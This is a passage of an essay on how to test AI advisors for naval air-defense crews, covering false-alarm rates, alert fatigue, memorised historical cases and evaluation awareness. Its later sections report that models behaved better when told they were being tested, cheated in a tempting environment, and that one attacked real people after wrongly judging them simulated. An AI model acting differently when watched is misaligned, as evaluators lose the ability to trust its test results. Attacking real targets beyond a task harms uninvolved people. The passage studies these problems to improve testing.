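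Crews usually make mistakes much more often in simulations than in real service. If they would have been wrong in 40 of the 200 runs without its help, the advisor corrected 30% of the wrong decisions and turned about 3% of the right ones into wrong ones. The table applies those rates to real service, assuming that only 1 in 100 decisions would be wrong without the advisor.

| | Simulation | Service |
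|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 200 | 10,000 |
| Wrong without the advisor | 40 | 100 |
| Corrected | 12 | 30 |
| Right without the advisor | 160 | 9,900 |
| Spoiled | 5 | About 310 |

The same advisor would now spoil ten decisions for each one it corrected. At these rates, it increases the number of correct decisions only if crews would otherwise be wrong more than about 9% of the time. That might be true just before a shot at an ambiguous contact, but it is very unlikely over a whole watch. Real decisions may also be easier, so the advisor might challenge fewer of the correct ones. A tester should report the two rates separately, and the difficulty of the cases, so that a navy can recalculate the result for its own conditions.

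### Months of ordinary watches

A simulation lasting an afternoon cannot show whether crews will still check challenges after hearing hundreds of false ones. The time a navy would need to find out depends mainly on how often the advisor issues challenges. In the earlier illustration, an advisor that challenged readings throughout the watch made about five false challenges a day.

If a crew checks 80% of challenges at first, a navy would need about 39 early challenges and 39 later ones for a good chance of detecting a fall to 50%. At one challenge about every 4.8 hours, this takes about 375 hours on watch, or nearly seven weeks for a sailor who stands watch eight hours a day. The navy would need about 170 challenges in each period to detect a smaller fall from 50% to 35%, like the one doctors showed over 36 weeks in a study cited by Ancker and colleagues. That takes about 1,630 hours, or nearly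 seven months. These planning estimates are probably minimums, since fatigue may set in slowly and a crew's responses are not independent.

An advisor that spoke only before a shot might challenge a ship's crew once a month, so 78 challenges would take six and a half years. Pooling 40 ships would produce that many in two months, but each crew would have heard only about two, too few to cause fatigue. A navy could instead run drills in which this advisor misses a planted error, to see whether crews still check for themselves.

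People can continue to heed an AI's advice after long use. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) studied an AI that warned clinicians in Kenya about possible errors. The share of visits that initially drew its most serious alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study, apparently because clinicians had learned to avoid the errors. The tool's effect also grew after the clinics encouraged staff to use it. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the AI said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant.

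Fewer challenges at sea could likewise mean that a crew had improved, that the traffic had become easier or that a software update had made the advisor less likely to challenge the crew. To help analysts tell these apart, logs should record the software version, the evidence the advisor had, the crew's expectation at the start of the watch, any checks the crew made on its consoles, and the time of each step. They should also record what the contact turned out to be, which will be hard when an unidentified aircraft flies away. But if analysts keep only the contacts they can identify, shootdowns and attacks will be overrepresented, because people investigate those cases.

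Even with good logs, it will be hard to tell how many lives the advisor saves, because there are too few engagements. The whole 2003 Patriot campaign had eleven. If 100 engagements pass without a mistaken shot, the true rate of mistakes could still be as high as about 3%.

### Memory, expectation and suspicion

A language model tested on a replay of the Vincennes shootdown may answer from memory. To detect this, the tester can keep the departure from Bandar Abbas, the timetable and the unanswered warnings, but have the contact dive toward the ship with a fighter's radar switched on. A model that still identifies the contact as an airliner is probably relying on memory. The tester can also compare the model's answers on the original case with those on a disguised version. Jensen and colleagues rewrote their historical cases so that they no longer described particular events. They also published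 the scenarios and answers, which lets others check the work, but later models may train on them, so a navy should keep some of its test cases secret.

Human participants have similar problems. Naval officers know about the Vincennes too, and anyone in a simulator expects something to happen. They may search harder for a trick than a tired crew would after many quiet nights, and they may take a challenge as a hint from the instructor. Long, uneventful sessions would reduce this effect, but few crews have time for them.

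Models can also suspect that they are being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests new models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that in 96% of runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. It also says that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

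A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave normally, so whether the suspicion changes its behavior matters more than whether it has the suspicion. There is little evidence on this. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic found signs of test awareness shaping a substantive choice in 43% of its automated audits of Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's report gave little indication of how large the effect was or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

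peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured the effect directly in a small experiment that its author calls very tentative. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in an environment designed to tempt it, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that this was a benchmark of agent behavior. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference, with cheating falling from 57% to 53%. If an advisor responded in the same way, it might resist the captain's opinion in every test and give in to it at sea.

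The opposite mistake, treating a real attack as an exercise, may be more dangerous. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in replications that the model frequently reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. An advisor that had met attacks only in simulations might similarly mistake a real missile for part of an exercise, and asking it whether the danger is real would not be enough to rule this out.

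Testers can measure how suspecting a test affects the advisor by telling it at random that a scenario is a test, that it is a live watch, or nothing. If its assessments differ, its test scores are a poor guide to its behavior at sea. Its written reasoning may not show that it suspects a test, just as it may not show the captain's influence. According to 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra could solve math problems without writing out any working, including problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the previous best model could only manage problems that would take about 6 minutes.

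A navy could also run the advisor on a working ship but hide its messages from the crew, so that a false challenge could not stop a shot. Analysts would later compare the messages with what the contacts turned out to be. The data would come from a real watch, so the model would have little sign that it was being tested. This would give a realistic count of false challenges, but it would not show how the crew would respond to them.

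### Systems already in service

None of these studies tested an AI that challenges an air defense crew's threat expectation with seconds left, or an AI advisor that a military already uses. The wargames used general-purpose models, as did *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a benchmark of legal risk, moral harm and regional bias in models' military decisions. Jensen and colleagues warn that a model with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the ones they tested, and they want each such system to be independently evaluated.

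Militaries may have done more testing in secret, but the history of the Patriot missile system is a reason not to assume that secret testing is enough. The Army's tests had revealed the system's misclassifications before 2003, but the crews never learned of them.

Press reports about Maven in the war with Iran describe what officials thought went wrong in particular operations, but they cannot show how often the system's advice improved or worsened a decision. The planned changes, which would let Maven or a similar system flag inconsistent target records, would be easier to test than an advisor on a ship. Staff could run the software on a mix of old records with known errors and correct ones, then count how many of each it flags.
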